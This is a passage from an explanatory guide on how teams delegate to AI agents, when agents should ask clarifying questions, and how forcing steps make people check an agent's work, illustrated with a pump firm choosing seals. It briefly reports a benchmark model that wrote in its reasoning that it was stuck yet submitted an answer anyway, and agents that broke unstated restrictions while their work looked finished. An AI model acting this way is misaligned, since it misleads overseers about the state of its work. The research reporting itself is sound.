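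Once the three see the empty cell, they can fill it in a minute. The accountant agrees to open the two cheapest quotes by Wednesday and confirm what each price includes. Because the agreement specifies the task and the deadline, the others will know if it hasn't happened. A list like this should stay short, because nobody would read forty rows. Eight are enough for a choice of rubber seals.

A team should change an agent's permissions as it learns how well the agent works. Anthropic advises teams to track how an agent does on each type of task, and to widen its scope for that type after repeated successes. Some evidence suggests that impressions are a poor substitute for such a record. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in experiments that people delegated more when they were more confident that the AI would be correct. When they saw new evidence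 about its accuracy, they adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. A team that relies on its impressions may therefore keep old permissions too long, whether the agent has improved or got worse.

### Who should delegate to whom

In the supplier example, people give the comparison to the agent, and the agent gives the unclear quotes back to people. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared these two directions of delegation using a simple task. Participants labeled 100 photographs, choosing from ten options for each and earning five cents for every correct answer. The AI was an image classifier, which is far simpler than an agent.

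| Who did the work | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

People who could pass images to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI alone. When the AI passed images to people, the combination did much better than either alone. The AI handed over an image whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

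Reluctance to use the AI does not explain the difference. Participants delegated easy images less often, as they should, but their choices among hard images were unrelated to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to poor metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows. In a second experiment with 453 people, they explained a good rule to one group (delegate unless you are certain) and enforced it automatically for another. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over a group left to its own judgement, but people and AI together still did not significantly beat the AI alone. People followed the rule, but their certainty was often misplaced.

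The 87% needs some care because participants in that condition labelled all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which ones the AI would have handed over, so nobody experienced being given work by a machine. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested actual delegation with 196 people and an AI model that had learned from earlier human answers which images people were likely to get right. Some participants labelled images they knew the model had delegated, some labelled delegated images without knowing it, and others labelled a random selection.

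Both delegation groups performed better and were more satisfied with the task than the people who got random images, and knowing about the delegation made no difference. People's greater belief in their own ability accounted for the improvements. But the model had picked images that suited people, so their higher accuracy is partly due to the selection. In an office, an agent could just as well hand back the tedious cases, which people might enjoy less.

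Both experiments used pictures with known answers, and both AI systems could estimate their own confidence. The classifier that Fügener and colleagues used was well calibrated on average, with scores that implied 76.9% accuracy and an actual accuracy of 77%. An agent reading a supplier's terms may have no comparable score for whether it has understood the delivery clause. In both experiments, the AI only decided who should label a picture. It didn't set the goal or make the final decision, so the results are compatible with people leading the team.

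Evidence on larger tasks is thin. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved structured delegation of decision authority. It also warns that delegating shared tasks can disrupt the awareness that group members use to coordinate and infer each other's intentions. If the engineer used to hear about a supplier's late deliveries while chatting with the buyer, that may stop when the agent writes to suppliers instead. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) studied delegation in the other direction in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, reviewing the literature and interviewing practitioners. They found sources of tension that the standard remedies in the economics of delegation are not enough to resolve.

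Ju and Aral suggest that people may delegate too freely to agents partly because asking an agent for help, unlike asking a colleague, doesn't put a relationship or social standing at risk. The buyer might hesitate to ask the accountant to compare twelve quotes by tomorrow, and so think about whether the task is necessary or well defined. With an agent, the team can do some of that thinking in advance by writing down the conditions for handing work back. Written conditions also make the team less dependent on each person judging, case by case, what they can do better than the agent.

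### How commitments drift

A list describes the work as the team saw it when they made the list. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. People build enough shared understanding to work together, then act on it. As the work changes, their views of it drift apart, and at some point they have to rebuild that understanding. The stages can overlap, and people don't need to agree on everything to rebuild, as long as they have enough in common for the next step.

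Suppose that on Wednesday the director tells the engineer that the firm will also make a hot-water pump, and that the same seals should fit both pumps. The goal in the team's folder still reads "cheapest reliable seal for garden pumps". Although nobody has disagreed, the engineer now has a different goal in mind, the buyer has not heard about the change, and the agent is still collecting quotes for the old seal.

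Lindley and colleagues distinguish a record from its status. A goal or plan in a shared folder may be current or historical, upheld or superseded, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. The file looks the same in every case, so people and agents need a way to see and change its status. The paper draws on three teams where this went wrong in different ways.

The first was a small scientific team that worked with biological data and kept a shared repository for people and agents. Before any analysis, the team's agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the members often answered them together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and they could then settle the disagreement. But the agent's records left out much of the discussion that led them to agree. When members passed on code or analyses that an agent had produced, they often explained what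 it had done without giving the reasons the next person needed.

A machine-learning research team relied on meetings instead, with quarterly goals, two-week work periods and weekly discussions. Between meetings, members could think they shared an objective but understand its priorities differently, and often no one noticed until the next meeting. Agents made this worse because they increased the team's output beyond what any one person could follow.

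The third team was the researchers themselves. They stored goals, specifications and transcripts of every meeting in a shared environment that their agents could search. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often hadn't updated these when its thinking changed in conversation. By the time of writing there were 186 transcripts, and it was hard to tell which material an agent was using. More documentation did not solve the problem. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which files written to give agents context raised computing costs without generally improving the agents' success.

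Lindley and colleagues draw eight implications for designers from these cases and earlier research. Three concern what a team needs to understand. Systems should help people judge whether a record still applies instead of just retrieving it, show who has which role and who must verify what, and preserve useful disagreement and uncertainty. Three concern how to maintain that understanding. Systems should capture the reasons for important decisions, make clarification and feedback a normal part of the work, and help teams maintain their conventions. The last two concern when systems should intervene. They should show the status of a record to the people it affects, and prompt teams to rebuild their understanding before consequential actions, in proportion to the stakes.

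A moment is consequential when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. In the supplier example, sending an order and handing the comparison from the agent to the accountant are both consequential moments, but correcting a typing error in the table is not.

Nobody has yet tested the framework by applying it to new teams and seeing whether they do better. The two outside teams were small, with four and seven participants, and the third case is the researchers' account of their own work. The cases provide good support for the observation that records outlast the thinking behind them, but the eight implications are proposals.

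### What the agent does during the work

One way for an agent to keep commitments clear is to restate who owns a decision when it comes up. The pump firm's agent could head its draft with "The buyer chooses the supplier." This matters most when people have been talking informally, because an agent can mistake a remark for a commitment. The agent in the Google study turned brainstorming chats into project documents that no one had asked for or opened. It also responded to lively discussions by proposing meetings, and people then had the awkward task of declining a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had wanted. If the buyer writes "we should probably look at supplier C", the agent should ask whether anyone wants that done, and by whom, before adding it to the list.

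The agent should also state its assumptions where people will see them. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models, when writing turns in a conversation, did less than people to establish mutual understanding and tended to presume it instead. A line above the price table reading "I assumed that all prices include delivery" would have given the accountant a chance to disagree. A long list of trivial assumptions would make that line easy to miss, so the agent should start with the assumptions that could change the result.

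Agents can also point out tasks that nobody has taken. At Anthropic, one group of agents read through a backlog of software tasks, checked whether anyone was working on each, and rated the difficulty of those without an owner. Other agents then took on the easier ones, and people at first reviewed every decision. But an agent's involvement can also hide the fact that nobody has taken a task. A user in the Google study described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues stopped answering requests for help because the agent had replied and they assumed someone was dealing with the problem. An agent that cannot help should therefore say so and state that the request still needs a person.

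When the agent hands work over, it should include the open questions along with the result. The scientific team's experience suggests that these otherwise get lost. To illustrate, a useful handover to the accountant might read: "I compared twelve quotes. Supplier A is cheapest on the stated price, but I could not tell whether delivery is included. I left out two suppliers because their test data were from 2019." The accountant can see what to check and can question the agent's decision to drop two suppliers, which a finished table would not have shown.

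When something changes, the agent rechecks the commitments that depended on it. This remedies stale records, which caused trouble in the Google teams. Their agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and confidently cited old or speculative notes. It also read differences between successive versions of a document as contradictions. One morning, developers found a string of comments asking them to correct things that were not wrong, and dealing with these took time from their work.

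So rechecking can also do harm. At the pump firm, the news about the hot-water pump affects the test standard and perhaps the list of suppliers, but not who signs the contract. The agent should ask the engineer whether the old standard still applies, tell the buyer that the question is open, and leave the other rows alone. It can only do this if somebody tells it about the new pump or puts the news where it can find it, so people also have a duty to inform the agent.

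These five behaviours follow from theory and reported failures. Their effect on reliance is unknown, as is that of Wang and colleagues' proposal for agents that clarify commitments.

### The 2026 guidelines for teams with language-model agents

The guidelines that Yurrita and colleagues presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, cover more of a team's life than the supplier list does. The project began with the workshop of 15 specialists in human–AI teams. They watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on the web, and turned general design advice into requirements for an agent that could work in a team. The specialists asked for guidelines that address people as well as the AI, reflect that the two are not equals, and cover the work over time.

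The researchers then searched a computing library for empirical studies of people working with language models. They narrowed 241 papers to 93 and extracted 481 design recommendations, many of them overlapping. They combined these with the workshop's ideas to produce 27 guidelines, which they later cut to 24. Because research on agents was still scarce, many of the recommendations came from studies of simpler systems.

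Each guideline is a short rule for the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the wider organisation. At the start, the agent should tell its teammates what it can and can't do, and the organisation should provide training. During the work, the team should break down tasks together, people should be able to see what the agent is doing, and someone should correct an agent that strays from the team's goals. Under later guidelines, the team should record what it learned and the organisation should audit its teams periodically. Some guidelines concern feelings. For example, agents should adapt to people's emotional needs "when appropriate", a qualification the researchers added after experts questioned whether agents should do this at all.

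For the evaluation, ten other experts read about an agent that had caused a problem and used the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it. Five answered a survey, though the researchers discarded one set of answers because its quality declined, and five talked through their reasoning. The experts had minor doubts but considered all the guidelines relevant to a coding assistant and a legal assistant. They were less convinced that the guidelines were relevant to a travel assistant, and one asked who the team was supposed to be in that case. Some worried that step-by-step explanations could make people rely on an agent too much, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in the guideline about checking output.

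The exercise tested whether academic experts found the guidelines clear and useful for generating ideas, not whether teams that follow them work better. Yurrita and colleagues call the guidelines a starting point, and they are most useful for reminding a team of what it might have overlooked. None of the 24 rules, as worded, calls for naming one person for each decision or check, although the researchers recommend drawing on older work that formalises roles and responsibilities. A team that uses the guidelines should therefore add its own list of these names.

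### An owner who never looks

Even a complete list can fail if the named owner never does the check. The accountant might agree to compare the quotes, then receive a clear summary from the agent and reply "looks fine" without opening them. The row for that check would still have a name and an answer.

People may not notice how much they delegate to AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that how much participants said they delegated did not match how much they delegated when researchers observed them on a new task. Novices overstated the human share of the work. Experts tended to break the problem down, steer the AI and review its work critically, while novices more often pasted in the task and accepted the result after a superficial review. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because participants had described their usual work, while the task in the study was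 unfamiliar.

This affects whom a team should name to check the work. The accountant knows how a delivery charge changes a yearly cost and is likely to ask the right question about it. If the firm gave that check to the engineer because the accountant was busy, the engineer might approve the work without questioning it. The firm may do better to use ten minutes of the accountant's time than an hour of the engineer's.

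The team can also ask for a written result that is hard to produce without checking, since a tick in a box doesn't show that anyone looked. An accountant who writes "A's price excludes delivery, which costs €6,000 a year, and B's includes it" (figures again illustrative) has probably read both quotes, and has at least made a specific claim that the buyer can verify in a minute. The agent should not draft this sentence for the accountant, who could then approve it without reading the quotes.

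Sometimes the owner cannot do the check because a tax deadline moves or a child is ill. Cohen and Levesque's condition then requires the accountant to tell the others that the quotes are still unread. The agent puts "nobody yet" back in the fifth row until one of them takes over the check.

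## Deciding when the agent should ask a person

The pump firm's list covers what the agent must hand back, but not how often it should interrupt someone with a question. Suppose supplier A's quote doesn't mention delivery. The agent can search the firm's old invoices for a delivery charge, or it can ask the buyer, who has ordered from A before. It can also leave the matter open for now and work on the other quotes. If it guesses instead, the guess will look like a fact once it's in a table.

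A clarification request is a question the agent asks a person to get information it lacks and needs for the task. Each request takes some of that person's attention, so an agent that asks too much saves nobody any work, but if it asks too little, the team ends up relying on guesses.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for deciding when an agent should ask the user. His program LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

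Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the action, and let *u* be the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected values of the three options are:

- EU(act) = *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted)
- EU(ask) = *p* · *u*(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(ask, unwanted)
- EU(nothing) = *p* · *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(nothing, unwanted)

The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. For example, if a buyer writes "we should probably look at supplier C", the agent has to decide whether to send C an enquiry.

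| Option | Buyer wants the enquiry | Buyer does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Sending the enquiry is then worth *p*, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. The agent should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between about 0.29 and 0.89, and send the enquiry when it is above about 0.89.

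These cut-off points depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the person is absorbed in something else, so the system should be more certain before it acts. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because users spent more time on them before they were ready for help.

LookOut had to guess what its user wanted. An agent comparing suppliers usually knows the goal and lacks a fact. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory to this case. Let *V* be the expected value of the best choice the agent can make with what it knows now, and *V*(*y*) the same after it hears the answer *y*. The value of a question *q* is

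VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) · *V*(*y*) − *V*,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost to the person, and stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that A's price of €41,000 includes delivery, and a 30% chance that delivery adds €6,000. B costs €44,000 with delivery. If the agent had to choose now, it would choose A, at an expected cost of €42,800. If it knew whether A's price included delivery, it would choose A at €41,000 in 70% of cases and B at €44,000 in the rest, for an average of €41,900. The answer is therefore worth €900, far more than two minutes of the buyer's time. But if B cost €48,000, A would be cheaper with or without the delivery charge, so the answer would be worth nothing, even though the agent was just as unsure. An agent that asks whenever its confidence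 is low would treat these two cases the same.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities themselves and tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method depends on how accurate the model's estimates are, and it looks only one question ahead.

### When several agents share one person

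Both rules treat the burden of a question as fixed. But if one person oversees several agents, a question from one also delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation.

In their model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact. Time passes in equal periods, treated here as hours. In each hour an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also send the person a question and carry on while the question waits. The person is free in any hour with a fixed probability, here called *h*, and when free answers at most one question. If the agent finds the fact before the person answers, it withdraws its question.

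There are four costs:

- *w*, for every hour that a task remains unfinished
- *c*, for each search
- *κ*, for notifying the person of a question
- *η*, for the person's time in answering it

Notifying and answering have separate costs because a question that the agent withdraws has already interrupted the person but needs no answer.

#### How failed searches change the odds

Let *p* now be the chance that the answer is on record at all, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if it is. After *k* failed searches, there are two possibilities. Either the answer is not on record, which had probability 1 − *p*, or it is on record and the agent missed it *k* times, which had probability *p*(1 − *a*)^*k*. The next search can succeed only in the second case, and then with probability *a*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it succeeds is

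*q*(*k*) = *p* · *a* · (1 − *a*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p* · (1 − *a*)^*k*).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an old invoice shows whether A charges for delivery, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding such an invoice if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of succeeding (0.6 × 0.5). Each failure makes it more likely that no such invoice exists, so the next search is less likely to succeed. The chance falls to about 21% after one failure (0.15 / 0.70), 14% after two and 8% after three.

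When asking becomes better depends on the costs. Wang, Liu and Wang work through a case with these same probabilities, in which an hour's delay and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is free half the time. The results below apply that case to the pump firm, with an agent that has no other work left. All costs are illustrative and measured in hours of delay.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Ask now if notifying the buyer costs no more than |
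|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 11.7 |

If interrupting the buyer does as much harm as one hour's delay, the agent should ask immediately. If it does as much harm as three hours' delay, the agent should search once and ask if that fails. If it does as much harm as eight hours' delay, the agent should search three times before asking.

#### Two thresholds

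An agent with no other work left needs one threshold for when to ask and another for when to stop searching after it has asked. While the person is busy, another search is worthwhile as long as

*q*(*k*) · (*η* + *w*/*h*) > *c*.

The term in brackets is what a successful search would save, which is the cost of the answer plus the delay while the agent waits an average of 1/*h* hours for the person. For the pump firm this term equals 3, so the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. The condition doesn't include the cost of notifying the buyer because the firm has already incurred it. When interruptions do little harm, the agent should therefore ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

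#### Why other work can justify asking sooner

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that having plenty of other work can be a reason for an agent to ask its questions early rather than put them off. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well search for it first. An agent with other work loses less time by waiting because it can work in the meantime, whereas a search would delay that work. The pump firm's agent should therefore ask about A's delivery charge before it starts converting the other eleven quotes into yearly totals.

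In one of their examples, a single search shows whether the answer is on record, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An agent without other work searches first, and the person answers half the time. If the agent has one unit of other work left, the best policy is to ask immediately, and the person answers 75% of the time. In the same example, letting the agent withdraw questions also raises the share that the person answers from 50% to 75%, but it lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. A team that judges an agent by how rarely it asks could therefore end up with a worse agent.

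### Which question to answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when several questions are waiting, no method of scoring each task on its own, for instance by urgency, and answering the highest first is always optimal. They give a small counterexample.

In the pump firm's version of this example, the buyer oversees three agents, which are buying seals, motors and boxes. The seals are the most urgent, but that agent has a 75% chance of settling its question with a search. The chance is 10% for the motors and zero for the boxes, which are the least urgent. The buyer is always available but can answer only one question an hour. If only the seals and motors are waiting, the buyer should answer the seals question first, at an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14. Once the boxes are waiting too, that order reverses and the buyer should start with the motors, at 7.36 against 7.65. The seals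 agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the buyer free to answer the boxes question.

Working out the best plan for the whole group quickly becomes impractical, since the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The researchers' shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, solves only small problems exactly. It first calculates what each task *i* would cost if it had a person to itself, *V*ᵢ, and then what each pair would cost if the two tasks shared one person, *V*ᵢⱼ. The difference,

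Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ,

is the price the two tasks pay for sharing that person's attention. The sum of all the single costs and all the pair prices gives an estimate of the group's future cost. Each hour, the policy picks the combination of searches, work and questions that has the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

The price is easy to calculate when two agents can do nothing but wait for the person. If the person is free half the time, the agent helped second waits two more hours on average. If delay costs 4 an hour for one task and 1 an hour for the other, the task with the lower delay cost should wait, and the price is two hours at 1 an hour, or 2.

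The policy is optimal when at most two questions are unresolved. It is within a factor of two of optimal when searching can no longer succeed.

#### How well the policy did

Wang, Liu and Wang tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks, few enough that they could compute the optimum. The policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

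Most of this saving does not depend on the pair prices. A simpler policy that evaluates each task sensibly but ignores the competition between tasks was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, though 21% above it in the worst case. The pair prices matter more in larger groups, where they saved 12.1% over the simpler policy with 48 tasks, compared with 2.3% with four. A person with two or three agents can probably do without the pair prices.

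In a case study, language-model agents each had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit the agent hadn't been told. An agent could extract the quotes and calculate costs without knowing the limit. It could search, which returned six documents that might include the real limit among drafts and outdated versions, or ask a person, played by a script. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and never mistook a draft or outdated limit for the real one, so the differences in cost came entirely from when they searched and asked.

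The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the person was always free and searching had a high cost. When the person was free only a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, it reduced cost by an average of 11.2% compared with the simpler policy. But each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the standard deviation of that reduction was 27 percentage points. The model predicts a 9.4% reduction in that setting, which is better evidence than the ten runs.

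#### What the model leaves out

Agents in the model never act on a guess, and every answer or successful search is correct. In an office, the buyer may misremember A's terms, and last year's invoice may be out of date. People also tend to check in for a while and answer several questions together. In the model, they answer one question an hour, and whether they are free in one hour doesn't affect their chance of being free in the next.

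The policy also requires known probabilities. When the researchers gave it wrong ones, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in one case it was 10% too high. When the probabilities understated how often the person was free, the simpler policy did better.

For a team that wants appropriate reliance, a more important omission is that a question counts only as a cost. If the agent asks the buyer about delivery, the buyer also learns that delivery is an issue, and may look at the other quotes differently. The model gives this no value, so a policy that minimises its costs could leave people knowing too little to judge the result. (Questions meant to make people think, and requests for permission, need rules of their own.)

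### Whether agents notice what is missing

All of these rules apply only once the agent has recognised that it lacks something. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to recognise this.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, trained annotators left three to five necessary pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of these gaps.

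The four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing pieces. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The test is deliberately strict, since an agent must fill every gap to pass. Still, the best model on the database tasks asked about only 61% of the gaps, and 46% of its questions were irrelevant. It also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

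These models date from early 2026, and newer ones do better but have not closed the gap. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client with no time limit, and then wrote the software. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed every test on 67% of the tasks.

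The researchers compared two cheaper models with and without questions.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a very large difference, but it recovered only 62% and 52% of what was lost to the missing information. One reason is that agents stopped asking too early. Across the nine models, the client had on average fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent ended the conversation.

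An agent's silence is least informative when the missing information is a rule about what it must not do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred or removed different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and recorded 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

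Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked something with the same system's average result under full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations. An agent that has no hint of a rule has no reason to ask about it, and its work looks finished. If nobody tells the pump firm's agent to keep A's price from B, it may never come across anything that prompts the question, so people have to state such restrictions at the start.

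### Early questions and late ones

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. The researchers removed one piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps, whether or not the agent had asked. In the set of tasks with the clearest results, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded in 40% of cases, where success meant that at least one of three attempts worked. Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the expected steps succeeded in 78% of cases, and those that learned it after 30% succeeded in 50%. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped.

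Answers about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly than answers about the goal. Early answers raised the success rate from 33% to 46%, and answers given halfway through still raised it to 36%. Unlike a wrong goal, which affects every later step, a wrong source affects only the steps that use it, and agents can sometimes find the right one by exploring.

The paper's abstract goes further and states that answers after the halfway point are worse than none. The detailed results give this claim little support. Very late answers about inputs coincided with lower success in one set of tasks, but in a set of programming tasks, even answers given 90% of the way through were better than none. Some of the groups were also very small.

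The same researchers ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The questions came on average about halfway through the work, which is late for a question about the goal. All three models are now old, so the timing may have improved.

Li and colleagues found a stronger reason to ask early. When they let the two cheaper models ask questions while coding, instead of asking them all first, success fell from 49% to 26% for one model and from 39% to 13% for the other, even though both had more chances to ask. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers, but they did not test whether stronger models have the same problem.

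Many gaps appear only when an agent looks at the material, so asking everything at the outset is not a solution either. When Trinh and colleagues gave one model only the task description, with no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The two findings are compatible if the agent explores first and builds afterwards, as the agents in *SWE-Clar* could. The pump firm's agent could read all twelve quotes, note which ones lack delivery information, and send its questions before it starts on the table.

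### Questions a person can answer

A well-timed question doesn't help if the person doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information from each of 500 software fault reports and had two models write questions about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, and compared the wording of answerable and unanswerable questions.

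Answerable questions tended to ask for something the person could see or share, such as an error message, while unanswerable ones asked about the program's inner workings. Answerable questions also tended to ask for a precise value ("Which Python version?") rather than a judgement ("What is the optimal version?"), for the smallest useful piece of information, and for things the person could do or observe directly. The differences were statistically significant but modest. In the pump firm, "Did supplier A charge us for delivery last year?" meets all four conditions, while "What is your preferred approach to total cost?" meets none.

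Asking more questions did not reliably improve results, and as the number grew, a smaller share was answerable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to generate questions about information that matters and that users are likely to have. An agent given the answers to this model's questions solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full report. Questions from GPT-5, a much larger model, led to about the same success rate (35.6%), but GPT-5 averaged 5.1 questions per task, compared with 3.0 for the small model. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, only slightly higher than without questions.

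An agent can also generate a wide range of possible questions, then filter out the unnecessary ones before asking a person. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that, with a limit of five questions per task, this method balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than letting the model decide whether to ask.

The fault-report experiment used simulated users that answered from the original report. They could not get tired of questions or give a careless answer to make the questions stop. The pump firm would have to find out for itself how many questions a busy buyer will answer properly in a morning.

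## Getting a person to think before accepting the agent's work

An agent can ask the buyer a question even when it doesn't need the answer, because working out the answer makes the buyer look at the quote. This is a forcing step, which makes a person think or answer before seeing or accepting the agent's work. Researchers call such steps "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative, so that they don't rely on a quick first impression.

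Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another version had no AI.

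When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had a forcing step (a standardised difference of 0.36, which is fairly small). The first group found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases and the second in 27%, compared with 49% for people without AI, so the forcing steps undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. Over all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56% and 57%), so the forcing steps probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

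The more participants in the experiment trusted a design and wanted to use it again, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The experiment's best-known finding, that people liked the most effective designs least, is about this correlation and doesn't rank the designs. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their average preference for the two kinds of design hardly differed, and the three forcing steps worked about equally well. The correlation is still a good reason not to choose a forcing step by asking people which one they enjoy.

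The benefit also depended on the person. When the advice was bad, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who like effortful thinking. Among the others, the change was small and not statistically significant. Both groups improved on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

### Recording one's own view first

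A person who writes down their own answer before seeing the agent's can compare the two. People who haven't done this tend to start from the answer they are shown and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

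Writing an answer down first doesn't remove the AI's influence. Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer expects a seal to last four years, the agent estimates six, and the engineer settles on five. The engineer has moved halfway towards the agent's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts recorded their own estimates first and still gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are, but it is a problem if people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

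*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling whether a language model's advice was better than their own answer. The 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in photographed jars. Everyone answered first, then saw the model's advice and answered again. On the reasoning questions, participants who saw plain advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was better than their own answer, but also 56% of the time when it was not. Across all versions of the experiment, participants' confidence on these questions rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

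The drawback of this step is that the person has to do the work themselves. If the buyer read and ranked twelve quotes before looking at the agent's ranking, the firm would hardly need an agent. A quicker option is for the person to write down only what they already know. The buyer could list the costs that the price should include, and the engineer could name the test that a cheap seal is most likely to fail. If "delivery" were on the buyer's list, it would be easier to notice that the agent's table left it out. However, the experiments tested complete answers, so the value of short notes is uncertain.

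### Choosing when to see the answer

The agent can also hold back its answer until the person asks for it. Unrequested advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke resistance, and a person who has to click a button to see the answer may think about the problem first. A delay gives people time to form a view. The pump firm's agent could show its table of quotes immediately and put its recommendation behind a button.

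The button takes little time to use, but a buyer in a hurry will click it straight away without thinking first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the button, the 30-second wait and answering first, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer the slower designs.

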